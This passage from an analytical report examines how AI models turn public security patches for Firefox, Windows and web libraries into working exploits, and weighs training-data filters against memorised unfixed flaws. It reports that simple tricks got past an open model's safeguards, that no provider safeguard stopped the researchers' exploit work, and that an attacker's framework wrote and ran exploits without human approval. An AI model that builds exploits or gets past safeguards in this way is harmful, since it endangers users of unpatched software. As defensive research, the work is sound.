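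The exploits worked against the engine running as a separate program, not against Firefox. Xiao and colleagues chose the engine because real browser attacks most often begin there, but an attacker would also have to escape the browser's sandbox, find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The model produced no proof of concept for four of the 18 fixes and no exploit for another six. These failures matter less to an attacker, who can try every fix and needs only one exploit to work.

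Because a single success could be luck, the researchers repeated the proof-of-concept task 50 times per fix with three of the models. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 50 attempts for seven of the fixes, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so for only one.

### The same question for Windows

Windows has no public commits. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, and an attacker has to compare the old and new versions of the compiled program to find what changed. The second half of the study therefore covers released fixes, where the attacker has to build an attack before users install the update.

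Xiao and colleagues tested models on 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026. Each flaw could give someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine. For each one, the researchers gave the models the vulnerable and fixed versions of the program, Microsoft's public debugging information, an approximate reconstruction of the source code, a list of the functions that had changed, and the advisory. The models could test their work on a Windows machine running the vulnerable version.

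| Model | Proofs of concept, out of 21 | Full exploits, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |

Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours. The 18 cost about $2,200 at Anthropic's usual prices, or about $120 each. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. These times exclude about two hours the researchers spent beforehand reconstructing source code for all the files.

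Companies install Windows updates much more slowly than this. Windows Autopatch, which manages updates for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's machines, and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise. Their results fall slightly short of that, since 13 of the 21 patches yielded no exploit and the eight exploits together cost more than a few thousand dollars. All eight also work only if the attacker is already running code on the machine.

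Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview wrote proofs of concept for 13 of them. A proof of concept that only causes a crash is not an exploit, so this doesn't refute the ratings, but the model also gained full control through a flaw from the "unlikely" group. This gives administrators some reason to worry if they use such ratings to decide which patches can wait.

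### An open model against the whole browser

Few attackers could have repeated Anthropic's test in June, because the company offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. That changed in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it too could build complete exploits, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM 5.3 first among open-weight models, about level with the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

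Barry's employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, then tried GLM 5.3 on Firefox. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a set-up meant to resemble an attacker with little skill and limited money. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, the model received a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all the information public on that version's release day. One instruction was to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version. The model then worked alone for up to 48 hours and chose which fixes to use.

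This task was harder than Anthropic's in two ways. The model had to find the security fixes among Mozilla's other commits, even though Mozilla describes them as ordinary improvements in its commit messages. It also had to defeat the whole browser. An attack counted only if opening a web page was enough for the attacker to steal a file from the user's computer.

GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. The fastest attempt took about 12 hours, and a successful attack cost about $1,000 per version. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, mostly on preliminary tests and on building a realistic environment cut off from the internet. The $1,000 is therefore the cost of one more attack for somebody who already has a working set-up. A beginner would also have to pay for at least some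 of the preparation, although criminals can share tools once one of them has built them.

Public fixes alone were not enough to attack the most recent versions, because every successful attack also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's normal protections. KIberblick reports that the model found this flaw again by itself in each attempt. This is worse for Mozilla than an attack built only from public fixes, but it is weaker evidence about the patch gap, because part of the attack did not come from any fix. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect this to make similar attacks harder, but it isn't known whether the same approach would work against 159.0.

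None of the providers' safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but they say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

Epoch also spent around $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. The attacks of August 2026 support their caution, because somebody exploited two V8 flaws whose fixes were public but had not shipped, probably by working from the fixes. The failure does show that a public fix doesn't automatically lead to a cheap attack. Turning one into an attack may take more skill than GLM 5.3 has, at least against a browser with Chrome's defences.

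### Mozilla's plan to stagger its fixes

Mozilla had reached a similar view of the danger by the end of October. In a post summarised by Antipov (2026) in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, the Mozilla engineer Bobby Holley reported signs that GLM 5.3 can exploit some flaws that stronger models had found and Mozilla had since fixed. Antipov doesn't mention Epoch's test, so the post may not be a direct reply to it.

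Part of the problem comes from Mozilla's success at finding flaws. Since February, its developers have used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to look for them, and they have released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Each fix gives attackers another starting point until it ships.

Besides releasing updates faster, Mozilla has gone back to keeping regression tests secret until the fix ships, which is stricter than its written guide. It also plans to control which fixes are public at the same time. If it publishes fixes for the page-displaying process and for the sandbox in different weeks, an attacker reading the code will find only half of what a full attack usually needs. Ament and colleagues recommend much the same.

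Epoch's results suggest a limit to this plan. On the newest versions, the public fixes gave GLM 5.3 only part of an attack, and it found the rest unaided. Staggering would work best if Mozilla has already used its stronger models to remove most of the flaws a weaker model could find, as it hopes. Mozilla has given no date for the change, and Holley doesn't want it to slow repairs.

### Evidence from real servers

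The cohttp case from August 2026 also concerns an unreleased fix. Nobody has shown that publishing it caused the matching requests that Madhavapeddy saw about ten minutes later. Showing this would require comparing those requests with traffic to his server on earlier days, or to unrelated servers in the same hour.

Anyone watching the repository would have had several days to use what they learned before the release. KIberblick's *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (2026) dates the pull request to 14 August and the release to two weeks later, but Madhavapeddy's own post announces the release on 22 August, eight days after the pull request.

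His other observation is better founded because it comes from a test on his own machine. Before studying the proposed fix in detail, he gave an AI agent cohttp's code and only a rough description of the kind of problem to look for. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused to help. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, found several related flaws, and his agent wrote an exploit that worked against a local test server in less than a minute. He takes this to mean that a rumour about a flaw can be as useful to an attacker as the fix.

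This only works if the rumour is a good one, and Madhavapeddy's was, because he had read a private report of the flaw. He also cites a 2024 experiment in which Fang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent 15 known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the CVE description, and one (7%) when it did not. Models have improved greatly since then, and the difference may now be smaller. But an agent that knows where to look still has much less code to search.

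He mentions that attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after its advisory, although no proof of concept was public. For a flaw in Langflow, it took 20 hours. This speed doesn't prove that the attackers used AI. He also cites an average "time to exploit" of minus seven days, compared with about 63 days in 2018 and 2019. An average below zero means that many attacks began before there was a patch, so the figure mostly reflects zero-days and is of little use for estimating how fast anyone can turn a fix into an attack.

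There is more direct evidence of attackers using AI on released fixes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes an attacker's framework called exploit_agent, which investigators found on an exposed server. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the framework used several language models to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it without asking a person. Two months earlier, Google had said it knew of no fully autonomous attack system in use against real targets.

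The same server held data from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The system was therefore probably in real use, but the data may not have come from exploits written by the models, because the server also held password-guessing scripts that could have obtained it. Riley doesn't give a success rate, or the time or cost per exploit, so the framework is hard to compare with the laboratory tests.

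Google's researchers think attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on n-days than to search for zero-days, because a patch leaves much less to examine. Riley's account of two flaws in PaperCut, a print management system, fits this view. Attackers were using both flaws in late August, before anyone had disclosed them. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign began that reached hundreds of organisations. The company GreyNoise believes the exploits in that campaign also came from language models.

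| Case | Could users install the fix? | What the model or attacker worked from | Result | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Firefox's JavaScript engine | No, in the situation the test replayed | One security fix at a time, with both versions of the engine | 8 exploits from 18 fixes | About 1 to 12 hours |
| Mythos Preview, Windows kernel | Yes | Both compiled versions and the advisory | 8 exploits from 21 patches | About $2,000 each |
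| GLM 5.3, Firefox | No | Everything public on release day | All 6 versions, the newest with a second flaw | 12 to 48 hours, about $1,000 each |
| GLM 5.3, Chrome | No | Similar | No comparable attack | About $100,000 in total |
| cohttp | No | Perhaps the public pull request | Matching requests, cause unproven | About 10 minutes |
| exploit_agent | Yes | Released patches for web applications | Exploits run automatically, number unknown | Unknown |

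EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and built 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control. It is unclear whether OpenAI supplied the fixes, as Anthropic did. If it did, this is by far the largest demonstration that a model can work from fixes. If the model had only the vulnerable code, the result is more impressive but concerns a different skill.

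### Reading the fix or remembering it

In the laboratory tests, the models learned about the flaws from the Firefox diffs and the two versions of each Windows program that Anthropic gave them. Anthropic chose Windows flaws from after the knowledge cutoff of every model tested, so none of the models should have seen them in training. The Firefox fixes come from about the same time. They were public for a median of 19 days before release, so at least half became public on or after 5 February 2026. Mythos Preview, which was used in both tests, therefore probably hadn't seen most of them in training either.

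The dates are even clearer for GLM 5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Epoch used fixes that were still waiting to ship between mid-September and late October, so most of them were probably written after the model was finished. In the cohttp experiment, the agent had the library's code and Madhavapeddy's hint, but no public fix to remember, because he hadn't posted it yet.

The attacker's framework worked the same way, fetching new code after each patch announcement. All these models got their general skill at reading code and building exploits from training, but they found the particular flaw in the code they read. An attacker with access to a public repository can therefore use a fix on the day it appears, even if no model has been trained on it.

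## Does training on this material give a model usable knowledge of unfixed flaws?

Training sets for code models probably contain tens of thousands of security fixes, and a few of the flaws behind them are still open when the model is released. But there is little evidence that models memorize individual commits. To attack a flaw from memory, a model would have to recall which project has it, where it is in the code and how to trigger it.

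### What code training sets contain

The simplest kind of code dataset is a snapshot of each repository's files on one day. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, describe a large dataset built mostly this way. They used an archive dated 6 September 2023 and took only the latest commit on each GitHub repository's main branch.

A snapshot of libpicto from 25 March would contain the four new lines, but nothing showing that they were new. If the photo app's code were public too, its copy of the same file would still lack those lines, and the difference would reveal the flaw. The Stack v2 would probably not contain both copies, because its creators kept only one file from each group of near-duplicates.

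They did add some changes, in the form of pull requests. They found about 300 million, kept only those that a project had approved or merged, and had 3.3 million left after further filtering. If a repository had more than 1,000 suitable pull requests, they kept 100, so any particular fix in a busy project had less than a one in ten chance of being included. They also added GitHub issues, which are the entries in GitHub's bug trackers. They removed usernames, the clue that had most helped Barth and colleagues' simulated attacker, from both the pull requests and the issues.

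Model developers have since collected far more changes. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes training on 74 million commits from 140,000 popular repositories. Each example gave the model a commit message and the code before the change, and the model had to predict which files changed and how. For the libpicto commit, the input would have included the message "Check row length before copying", and the expected output would have included the four missing lines. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) used merged pull requests in two forms, as diffs and as sequences of commits with their messages.

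Epoch tested GLM 5.3 on Firefox, and Z.ai used similar material to train an earlier model in the same family. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the company combined code, diffs, issues and pull requests into single documents, and had about 10 million pairs, each made up of an issue and its pull request. Qwen also used "substantially more" pull requests and code reviews than before, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*.

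NVIDIA's *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 12.1 million merged pull requests from repositories with at least ten stars, along with linked issues and review discussions where available. If security fixes were as common there as in VulFixMiner's test projects (0.34% of commits), the collection would contain roughly 40,000 of them. The team also wrote out the histories of individual files, with commits ordered from oldest to newest. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) confirms that NVIDIA trained a released model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, on a mixture of this kind.

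Training data can also include text taken directly from bug trackers. The training mix in *OctoLong* (2026) has about 2.3 million samples of GitHub issue reports and pull request discussions.

These collections miss some of the projects that matter most. NVIDIA keeps only material under permissive licences, and The Stack v2 excludes code under copyleft licences, which require people who distribute a modified version to share its source. Both rules exclude the Linux kernel. Linux and Chromium also review changes outside GitHub, so a collection of GitHub pull requests would miss most of their fixes. A collection of commits like Seed-Coder's could still include them, because both projects keep copies of their code on GitHub.

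Developers of the best-known closed models disclose much less about their training data, although the EU's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of it. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, mentions software code but doesn't specify whether that includes commits, pull requests or issues. Where the form asks for a list of large public datasets, Google names only sectors, such as education and government.

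In August 2026 the Dublin research lab AIAL reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that it had found Google's and Anthropic's summaries only by accident, and OpenAI's in a general help page. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* had earlier found that open-source developers were the most forthcoming. The large closed laboratories probably use commit histories, since their competitors find them useful, but their documents don't show whether they do.

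### How old is the data when a model comes out?

Even if a fix is in the training data, the flaw may be closed before anyone can use the model. Several developers publish both the training data cutoff and the release date, and the table shows the lag between them. It uses Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google's summary. Astra's release date comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Where a developer gives only a month, the lag is a range.

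| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | November 2025 | 9 to 11 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 129 to 159 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026, to selected organisations | 126 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 63 to 92 days |

All four lags are much longer than the median of 19 days that the Firefox fixes in Anthropic's test had waited to ship. Claude Fable 5.1 has the shortest lag, so it is the hardest case. Suppose that on 30 June 2026, the last day of Fable 5.1's stated cutoff month, a crawler collected several newly published fixes and one public report of an unfixed flaw. The next table shows what would happen to each flaw if the delays matched cases from earlier sections.

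| Date | Event | Situation when the model came out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | A crawler collects the fixes and the report | – |
| 19 July 2026 | Firefox ships its fix after 19 days | Closed for users who update |
| 27 July 2026 | Chrome ships a fix as late as the V8 one of August 2026, after 27 days | Closed for users who update |
| **1 September 2026** | **Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1** | – |
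| 25 September 2026 | A downstream maker as slow as the photo app's ships its fix, after 87 days | Open for that product's users |
| 6 October 2026 | Chromium opens the tracker entry for a fix, after 14 weeks | Fix shipped, details still private |
| 18 July 2027 | A silent fix like Zephyr's reaches the vulnerability database, after 383 days | Fixed in the code, not announced |
| No known date | Someone repairs the flaw in the public report | Open for everyone |

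Chromium's 14-week restriction also limits what a crawler can collect. If the timer works properly, a tracker entry readable on 30 June describes a flaw that developers had marked as fixed by 24 March, more than five months before the model's release. A commit collected on the same day could be much more recent, because commits don't have this restriction.

A silent fix with a delay as long as Zephyr's would outlast all four lags, including Gemini 3 Pro's. The result is less clear for downstream products. With GPT-6 Astra's dates, a fix collected on the last day of data collection would have reached the photo app's users on 26 July, more than five weeks before the model came out. A few users never install any update, so the flaw stays unfixed for them regardless of the lag.

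Stated cutoffs are approximate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but says that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. A model's newest commits could therefore be much older than its newest news articles. A real cutoff is also sometimes a few months later than the stated one, which for Fable 5.1 could shrink the lag to a few weeks. Anthropic also gives a June 2026 cutoff for the newer Fable 5.2, so that model's data was older at release than Fable 5.1's.

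### How often must a model see something to remember it?

Repetition helps a model memorise text. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this the most widely confirmed result in the field, and adds that larger models can memorise a passage after fewer repetitions. Similarly, in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the number of times a fact occurred in the training data strongly predicted whether the model could recall it.

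*Position* (2025), a paper about privacy, argues that models pose no significant risk of repeating passages that appeared fewer than four times in training, partly because developers train on enormous collections and go through them very few times. Later training on a smaller dataset seems to work the same way. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that whether a small model memorised a passage depended on how much of the passage's wording recurred elsewhere in that dataset. The link was weaker for a set of company emails, many of which shared the same headers and disclaimers.

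Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the entire training sets of three models to measure how much text the models copy. They prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training documents (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and generated ten continuations of each. Only 0.14% to 0.52% of the continuations were at least 50 tokens long and matched a training document in full. When the prompts were ordinary sentences that didn't occur in the training data, at most 0.03% did.

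The models usually copied at least as much with no prompt as they did when given the start of a document. But most of what they copied without a prompt was licences, code and templates that appeared many times in the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found many licences among the passages a small model had memorised.

A silent fix normally has few copies. Singhal and colleagues trained on each of their natural sources about once. A model might still train on the same four lines of libpicto about three times in different settings: in the pull request, in the file's history and in a snapshot of the repaired repository. StarCoder2's developers allowed up to five passes through their data, so a model could train on a single pull request up to five times.

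A commit can also spread through forks, which are copies of a repository that other people develop separately. If 200 forks contained the libpicto fix and a crawler took them all, a model could read it 200 times. Published methods prevent much of this repetition. Seed-Coder's developers removed duplicates and accepted only repositories with at least 100 stars and 10 forks of their own, which few forks have. Singhal and colleagues removed duplicates by repository and pull request number. Their method wouldn't catch a fix that developers proposed separately for three release branches, or one that ten downstream projects each copied in their own pull request.

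Most downstream copies of a fix, and most blog posts and news articles that repeat the details, appear after somebody has announced the flaw. A model is therefore most likely to memorize the flaws that defenders also know best. Rebane's Chromium report is an exception, because news sites described it while the flaw was still open. But the fix seems to have reached Chrome users three months before Fable 5.1 came out.

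Singhal and colleagues also let the model read the dates, authors and identifying codes of commits in histories of code changes, but did not train it to predict them. The model would therefore be less likely to learn when a fix had landed, which an attacker looking for an unshipped fix needs to know.

These experiments measure word-for-word copying or recall of facts stated in plain language. An attacker would need only the gist of a fix, which a diff rarely states, and none of the experiments tests whether a model learns that. The models were also small. Those in Barmina and colleagues' study have up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), while GLM-5 has 744 billion. A model of that size may well memorize some commits that appear only once in its training data.

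### Vulnerabilities from before and after the cutoff

If models used memories of particular flaws, they should do better on flaws that became public before their training cutoff. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) checked this with 1,507 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 projects. Each model was given the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw, and asked for a proof of concept that crashed the old version but not the repaired one. The table shows the four models for which enough flaws became public after the cutoff to allow a comparison.

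| Model | Flaws disclosed before cutoff | Flaws disclosed after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) |

Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. GPT-4.1 did worse on them, but a difference of that size would appear by chance about one time in eight. Because there were so few newer flaws, its results are consistent with an advantage on older flaws of anywhere from zero to about eight percentage points.

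The descriptions could also hide the effect of memory, because a model gains less from remembering a flaw when it has been told what is wrong. In another version of the test, GPT-4.1 received only the vulnerable code and reproduced the intended flaw in 3.5% of cases. The rate was the same for flaws disclosed after its cutoff (5 of 142). Five successes are not many, but memory should have helped most in this version.

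Wang and colleagues sorted the flaws by disclosure date, so some flaws in the newer group may have had public fixes before the cutoff. This would make the two groups more alike than they seem. The models are also from 2025 and failed most of the tasks. A current model might make better use of whatever it remembers.

*SEC-bench* (2025) made a similar comparison with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, but used only 15 flaws from each side of the cutoff. GPT-4o repaired one more of the newer flaws than of the older ones, and Haiku one fewer (a difference of 6.7 percentage points in each case), so these results add very little evidence.

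All the older flaws in CyberGym had been disclosed, and OSS-Fuzz normally publishes the input that triggers a flaw along with its report. If models gained no clear advantage from training on these reports, they probably gain even less from a silent fix, where the only trace of the flaw is one unremarkable commit. This evidence is indirect, and a better test would add invented fixes to a training set and then ask the model about them.

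### Remembering a flaw and knowing how to read a fix

Training on millions of fixes may make a model better at interpreting new ones, even if it can't reproduce any of them. Irsan and colleagues found signs of this in a small Llama model, which recognised security fixes from after its cutoff about as well as older ones. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) gives a stronger result for a related task, in which an AI agent judged which of a code scanner's warnings were real. The agent had an F1 score of 95.5% on flaws from five projects, all fixed 10 to 12 months after the model's cutoff.

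The same study checked whether three models had memorised the answers to a public set of test cases. It gave them only the name of each case and asked whether the code was vulnerable. The models were right 50% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing.

It's harder to say how much of this skill comes from training on commits. Singhal and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of pull requests, repositories and similar material, without recordings of AI agents at work. After the same later training, it solved 60.5% of the tasks in a well-known bug-fixing test, compared with 59.7% for a model without that extra stage. With the recordings included, the score was 63.5%. Most of the tasks involve ordinary bugs, so the effect on security work could be larger or smaller.

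A model should learn about as much general skill from old commits as from new ones. A missing bounds check from 2019 looks much like one from June 2026, and most of the older flaws have long been public. Leaving the newest commits out of training would therefore remove whatever the model might have remembered about open flaws, but hardly any of its general skill. In Anthropic's and Epoch's tests, models built attacks from fixes they had probably never seen in training, which suggests that the skill is the greater danger.

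### Does a model that can open the repository need to remember it?

An attacker's model can usually open a public repository and read the latest commits. This is a strong objection to worrying about training data, because reading is more accurate than remembering and also covers fixes made after the training cutoff. In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 reproduced far more flaws when given the patch and the repaired code than when given only a description.

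Training data also can't show whether the project has shipped the fix since the cutoff. A model would have to look that up, and if it can, it can usually read the fix as well.

A model's memory could help an attacker without internet access, for instance one running an open-weight model on an isolated network, but this is a fairly weak objection. An attacker who knew in advance what software they would find could bring a copy of the repository with its full history. If they didn't know, the model would still be more likely to remember an old, well-known flaw in that software than a silent fix from the last month of its training data.

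A model's memory of unfixed flaws might also save an attacker money when searching many projects at once, though it would save little on a single project. If a commit and its surrounding code take 5,000 tokens, reading all of Firefox 3's 38.6 commits a day would cost about $2 at the $10 per million input tokens that both OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their top models. Reading two commits a day from each of 140,000 repositories would cost about $14,000 a day. A cheaper model could do the first pass for about $1,400 a day. A model that could list unfixed flaws from memory would avoid these costs, but no published test shows a model doing this.

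The case that models memorize unfixed flaws is stronger for hidden tracker entries. Rebane's report was briefly readable in May 2026, and Fable 5.1's training data runs into June. A crawler could have collected the report, and news coverage would have repeated the information, which helps a model memorize it. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can remove a single report from their copies.

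This would help an attacker only if the flaw stayed unfixed until the model was released. The flaw Rebane reported had already been open for 41 months, so another three would not have been surprising. But until the archived copies of the report also disappeared, a model with a browser could find it without having memorized any of it.

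## Can it be detected and excluded when training data is collected?

Nobody seems to have published a training-data filter aimed at undisclosed vulnerabilities, though a laboratory may use one privately. The closest published work, a survey of AI models for code titled *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), describes filtering training data to reduce models' exposure to insecure code patterns, so that they write safer programs. Such a filter would probably keep the libpicto fix, because the repaired code is a good example of secure code.

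A developer who wanted to exclude undisclosed vulnerabilities from training data would have to build a new filter from imperfect signals. These include the type of source, the age of the material, the project's releases, links to private reports, the changed lines, and CVE records that appear after the crawl.

### Leaving out trackers and commit histories

The simplest approach is to leave out bug trackers, pull requests and commit histories and train on a single snapshot of each repository's files, so that nobody has to judge individual commits. This excludes the clearest descriptions of unfixed flaws, which are usually in tracker entries. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) cites a finding that 98.7% of the issue reports linked from CVE entries predate the official disclosure, by a median of 13 days.

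Some revealing material still gets through. Copies of a file from before and after a fix can both end up in the training set. News articles and archived web pages can also describe a flaw, as they did the one in Rebane's Chromium report.

The developer would also lose millions of examples that pair a problem with its solution, which Qwen, Z.ai and NVIDIA have all made an effort to collect. Most of these are years old and concern ordinary bugs. Leaving out only the newest ones would give much of the same protection while removing far fewer examples.

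### How long should new material wait?

A holding period does this. The developer collects code and tracker entries as usual, but trains on them only after a fixed delay.

The delay should start when the material became public, and a commit doesn't reliably record that date. Git stores an author date, when someone wrote the change, and a committer date, when someone last applied it. Both normally come from a contributor's own computer, whose clock may be wrong, and contributors can set them to any value. Suppose libpicto's maintainer wrote the fix on 5 March, during the embargo, and pushed it (uploaded it to the public repository) on 20 March. A delay counted from the author date would end 15 days early. The hosting site has the push date. A crawler that visits often can also record the day it first found each commit, which may be slightly later than the push but never earlier.

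A 98-day hold matches Chromium's 14 weeks and is about five times the median Firefox gap of 19 days. It would also have covered the V8 fix that took 27 days to ship and the photo app's 87 days. If commits were spread evenly over ten years (about 3,650 days), the hold would delay about 2.7% of them.

The share is larger if the number of commits per year has grown, because the last few months then contain more commits than any earlier period of that length. With steady growth, the delayed share is (1 − e^(−rh)) ÷ (1 − e^(−rT)), where h is the hold in years, T is the number of years collected, and r is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If yearly volume doubles every two years, r is 0.347. A 98-day hold (h = 0.268) on ten years of commits then delays 0.089 ÷ 0.969, or 9.2%, of them.

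| Hold | Even volume | Growing 20% a year | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year | Earlier examples it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.8% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 5.5% | Photo app (87 days), Zephyr (383 days) |
| 98 days | 2.7% | 5.7% | 9.2% | 17.0% | Zephyr |
| 365 days | 10.0% | 19.9% | 30.2% | 50.0% | Zephyr |

The developer doesn't lose these commits for good, since the next model can train on them.

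The share of security fixes that a 98-day hold would cover is harder to estimate. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 31,935 CVEs that link to a fix on GitHub. In 97.1% of cases the fix came before disclosure, by a median of 18 days and a mean of 147. The hold would therefore cover well over half of these fixes, but some gaps must have been far longer to produce such a high mean. In the larger group of CVEs that Sridharkumar and colleagues studied, 15.4% had a gap of at least a year, although those gaps can start with a bug report rather than a fix.

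The delays may be getting shorter. *X.js* (2026), a collection of vulnerabilities in packages for the JavaScript system Node.js, compares the date of each fixed release with the date of its advisory. The median gap was 64 days for advisories published in 2021 and between 1 and 5 days in each year since 2023. The commits were public for somewhat longer before the advisory, because these gaps are measured from the release.

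A 98-day hold would have ended before the CVEs were published for two fixes in gVisor, Google's program for isolating untrusted software. According to *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), developers committed one fix on 15 March 2024 with the message "Apply image's file capabilities" and released it eight days later, 370 days before its CVE. The hold would have ended on 21 June 2024, about nine months before the CVE. The other fix, "Randomize TCP source port", shipped 445 days before its CVE. In April 2026 the developers extended it to five more places in the code that still used the same weak source of random numbers. The original commit could have led a careful reader to those places for more than two years.

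For tracker entries, the hold needs to be counted from the day the entry becomes public. Rebane's report was 41 months old when it became public on 20 May 2026, so a hold counted from the report's own date would already have ended. A hold counted from 12 February, when someone wrongly marked the flaw as fixed, would have ended on 21 May, one day after the report became public. Only a hold counted from 20 May would have worked, lasting until 26 August, well after the fix seems to have shipped. Even that hold depends on the flaw being fixed soon after the report becomes public, and nothing in this flaw's history would have led a developer to expect that.

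Code also ages between data collection and a model's release. Based on Claude Fable 5.1's stated cutoff, a 98-day hold would have made its newest code 161 to 190 days old at release. A developer could therefore require only that all code be at least 98 days old when the model is released. GPT-6 Astra, with a lag of 126 days, would have met this rule without a hold, while Fable 5.1 would have needed another 6 to 35 days. A holding period matters most for companies that release models soon after collecting the data.

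### Waiting until the fix has shipped

A developer could admit a commit only after the project has released a version that contains it, instead of choosing a fixed delay. Most projects mark each release in the repository with a tag, and a program can find the earliest tag that includes a given commit. Libpicto's fix would wait 14 days under this rule. For V8, the program would have to follow the releases of Chrome, because a V8 version number doesn't show when Chrome users receive the code. Some projects make no releases, so their commits would need a different rule.

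The larger problem is that people often install a release months after it comes out. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) tracked 832 vulnerabilities in Maven, the main distribution system for Java libraries. Where all the dates were available, the fixed release came before the vulnerability's NVD entry about 82% of the time. Downstream projects could often have updated before the entry appeared, but of 1,677 updates with recoverable dates, 85.3% came after it, by a median of 88 days.

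About half of the updates came more than 90 days after the fixed release, so a developer who waited for the release and then another 98 days would still admit many fixes too early. The true share of late updates is probably higher, because the 1,677 updates cover less than 4% of the exposed combinations of project and vulnerability and exclude projects that never updated. For 43% of the 832 vulnerabilities, the fix was silent, meaning it had no public link to any information about the vulnerability, which gave downstream projects little reason to hurry.

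In the same data, nine vulnerabilities, about 1% of the total, accounted for 39% of all the exposed combinations. This suggests that a developer could reduce exposure without delaying every commit further, by holding commits to the most widely used libraries for longer and leaving the rest on the ordinary schedule. A crawler can identify those libraries before anyone finds a flaw in them by counting how many projects depend on each one.

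### Private links and suspicious diffs

Barth and colleagues' simulated attacker found Firefox's security fixes through links to private tracker entries, and a developer could identify and exclude such commits the same way. The crawler would follow each link on the day it collects the commit and exclude the commit if the tracker refuses access. A later check could miss some of these commits because Chromium, for example, makes most private entries public after 14 weeks.

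The check is easy to run, but it works only for projects that put private reports in a tracker and link to them in their commits. Apache projects handle reports on private mailing lists and the Linux kernel team handles them by email, so many of their fixes have no such link. Other commits will link to entries that are private for unrelated reasons, such as a customer's data in a crash report. A crawler could also revisit the tracker entries it has already collected, because a change from public to private is a strong reason to delete the copy. Google, for example, hid Rebane's report again within two days.

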